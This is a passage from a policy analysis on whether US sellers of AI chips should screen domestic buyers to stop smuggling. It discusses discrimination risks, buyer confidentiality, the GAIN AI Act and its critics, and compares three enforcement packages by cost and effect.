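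Currently, a buyer refused by one seller can try another. If sellers shared their suspicions through a central database, one false alarm could lead every distributor in the country to refuse a company. A clearinghouse that showed only purchase totals would avoid this, as long as companies could correct mistakes. BIS could still receive reports of suspicious orders, but it would not pass them on to other sellers without investigating first.

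### Chinese owners and staff

A check on ownership could easily turn into a check on ethnicity. The foundry form includes a question about whether any company in the customer's corporate hierarchy has its headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5. Sellers have a reason to ask because a buyer with a Chinese parent company will need a licence to send the chips abroad. The founder's birthplace and the engineers' names don't affect whether the buyer needs a licence.

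Even a Chinese parent company is weak evidence that a buyer is smuggling chips. If buyers with Chinese parents were ten times as likely to divert chips as the average buyer in the example, 95% of their orders would still be honest. A seller might refuse all of these buyers anyway, because turning away an honest one would lose it a single sale, while supplying a smuggler could lead to a federal investigation.

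Refusing buyers because of their ethnicity would also be legally risky. Federal law has protected the right to make contracts regardless of race since 1866, and the Supreme Court held in 1987 that this protection covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department allegations that its export-compliance checks had placed unnecessary demands on some non-citizens it was hiring.

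Screening software can also flag the wrong person, because different Chinese names often look identical in the Latin alphabet. An American engineer may share a name with someone on a blacklist, so the seller should compare other details, such as an address or date of birth, before treating the two as a match.

A fair rule would make sellers ask every large buyer the same ownership questions and record the reason for each refusal. BIS could then look for sellers that reject Chinese-American companies unusually often. If Congress protects sellers from lawsuits by customers they turn away, it should still allow discrimination claims.

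### What buyers would have to reveal

To pass a full check, an AI company might have to reveal its owners, the models it plans to train, and the location and power capacity of its data centre. Competitors, spies and thieves would all want that information.

The chip designer might also use this information. NVIDIA decides which customers get scarce chips first, and some of those customers are developing chips of their own. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes one person as saying, "They can move you to the back of the line." A customer worried about this would not want to send NVIDIA its plans for competing hardware.

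An independent auditor could check the buyer's documents and tell the seller only whether the buyer had passed. This would cost more than sending the documents directly to the seller, but the auditor could reuse the result for several sellers. The seller would still need the buyer's name and delivery address, and BIS would need access to the full file if the chips disappeared.

### The industry's case and the GAIN AI Act

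Debate over whether American buyers get enough chips has mostly been about exports. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren co-sponsored, would have given American buyers priority. According to Mondaq, a company seeking an export licence would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to Americans first, had no backlog of American orders, and did not expect the export to create one.

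The Senate passed its annual defence bill, which included the act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). White House officials urged members of Congress to reject the act (Bloomberg Government, *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports*, 2025), and Congress then left it out of the final version.

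The industry's most detailed objections to the GAIN AI Act are in a September 2025 letter to congressional leaders from the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association (Neuffer 2025). Neuffer argued that any American could block an export indefinitely just by "signaling an interest in procurement", and that normal chip production time might count as a backlog. He also argued that companies would have to publish confidential prices and customer names, which could cause antitrust problems. The act would have covered some chips for games consoles and added more than 140 countries, and Neuffer warned that foreign customers might turn to other suppliers. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the act would restrict older chips that posed no security threat.

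Several of these are good objections to the act's wording. But Neuffer's claim that certification would be "virtually impossible" has looked weaker since January 2026, when BIS began requiring a similar certification for H200-class exports to China. BIS expected 100 more licence applications a year, so it apparently thought companies could meet the conditions. BIS's version allows for "normal lead times", though, and covers far fewer chips and countries.

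A distributor can check a buyer inside the United States without inconveniencing customers abroad, so the fear of losing foreign customers is a weak argument against domestic checks. The same is true of the warning in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that costly, unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips.

Some companies disagree with the trade group. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies backed the Chip Security Act and predicted "increased sales" and "faster export approvals". Domestic sellers could not expect faster approvals in return for checking customers, since they don't need approvals now.

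A better argument against domestic checks is that they would burden thousands of honest buyers to stop what may be a small part of chip smuggling. Chips bought inside the United States make up roughly 4% to 9% of the computing power in known smuggling cases, though their share in undetected cases may be different. The share could also grow as BIS tightens the export rules, because smugglers who can no longer order through countries such as Malaysia may try to buy inside the United States instead.

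### Does smuggling take chips from American buyers?

Supporters of wider duties can reply that smuggling already deprives American buyers of chips. NVIDIA rejected a similar argument about its legal exports, saying, "Our sales to customers worldwide do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" (Tom's Hardware, *'Doomer science fiction'*, 2025).

That is hard to reconcile with a long waiting list. An advocacy group quoted in Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales* said that in late 2024, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips were sold out for about the next 12 months. When NVIDIA can sell everything it makes, selling a chip to one customer makes another wait. A critic quoted by Transformer said that the chips for China use the same components and factories, so NVIDIA could make more Blackwells for Americans instead. NVIDIA could reply that it can't turn a finished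 H20 into a Blackwell, and that foreign sales help pay for more production.

Smuggled chips displace legitimate orders in the same way, but the smuggled chips traced to domestic sales are too few to affect the whole market. At EarthMade's price per server, those chips would have cost about $430 million, or 0.3% of what customers headquartered in the United States spent with NVIDIA in fiscal 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power of all smuggled chips is about 55 times the computing power of those traced to domestic sales. Protecting supply is therefore a good reason to act against smuggling worldwide, but a weaker reason for domestic checks.

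The checks would also delay some of the honest buyers they were supposed to help. In the example with one check, the check would free chips for honest buyers by stopping 40 diversions, but it would delay 498 honest orders. That could still be worthwhile if the delays lasted two days, but probably not if they lasted two months.

### Comparing three packages

The first package leaves the law unchanged and gives BIS ten more employees to follow up tips, inspect sites and warn sellers about known smugglers. The second requires sellers to check every buyer above a threshold, with a second check before they refuse anyone. The third adds a registry of all AI chips and random inspections.

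The costs in the table are illustrative. They use the prices above and the budget office's figure of $240,000 per employee. The registry estimate assumes 5,000 owners each spending 20 hours a year, 500 inspections at $10,000 each, and 60 BIS employees instead of ten.

| | Better use of current rules | Mandatory checks above a threshold | Full registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely detection | Orders that already look odd to an honest seller, and schemes that someone reports | 29 of 50 diversions in the example, but fewer if smugglers split their orders | The same, plus some chips that disappear after delivery |
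| What it would miss | Buyers with a plausible story | Dishonest sellers and later resales | Small thefts, and false entries that nobody inspects |
| Yearly cost | $2.4 million | $6.2 million | $33 million |
| Effect on access | Little change | Delays for some large buyers, especially new ones | The same delays, plus paperwork for every owner and second-hand buyer |
| Confidential information | Stays mostly with sellers | Sellers or auditors hold files on large buyers | The government knows where every chip should be |

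Even the registry's estimated cost of $33 million is about 0.02% of NVIDIA's fiscal 2026 revenue from customers headquartered in the United States. Ten times that amount would still be small relative to the market. The stronger objections to a registry are that it would make small owners report every sale and would create a database worth stealing.

Congress could ask for a cost study before requiring the same location checks or audits for domestic sales as for exports. The June text of the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee, 2026) would already require the Commerce Department to analyse the costs of the bill's security mechanisms, which apply to exported chips. Congress could add a paragraph extending that analysis to domestic sales.

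The second package would probably give the best return at first, as long as sellers could see a buyer's total purchases and had a deadline for finishing each check. The first package would be a sensible start whatever Congress decided, since it needs no new law except to fund staff. But it would do little about a plausible buyer such as EarthMade.

A registry could begin with the large purchases that sellers were already checking, so that BIS could inspect some of those chips a year later. If inspectors kept finding chips missing, or if smugglers moved to smaller orders, Congress would have a reason to extend the registry to all other buyers.
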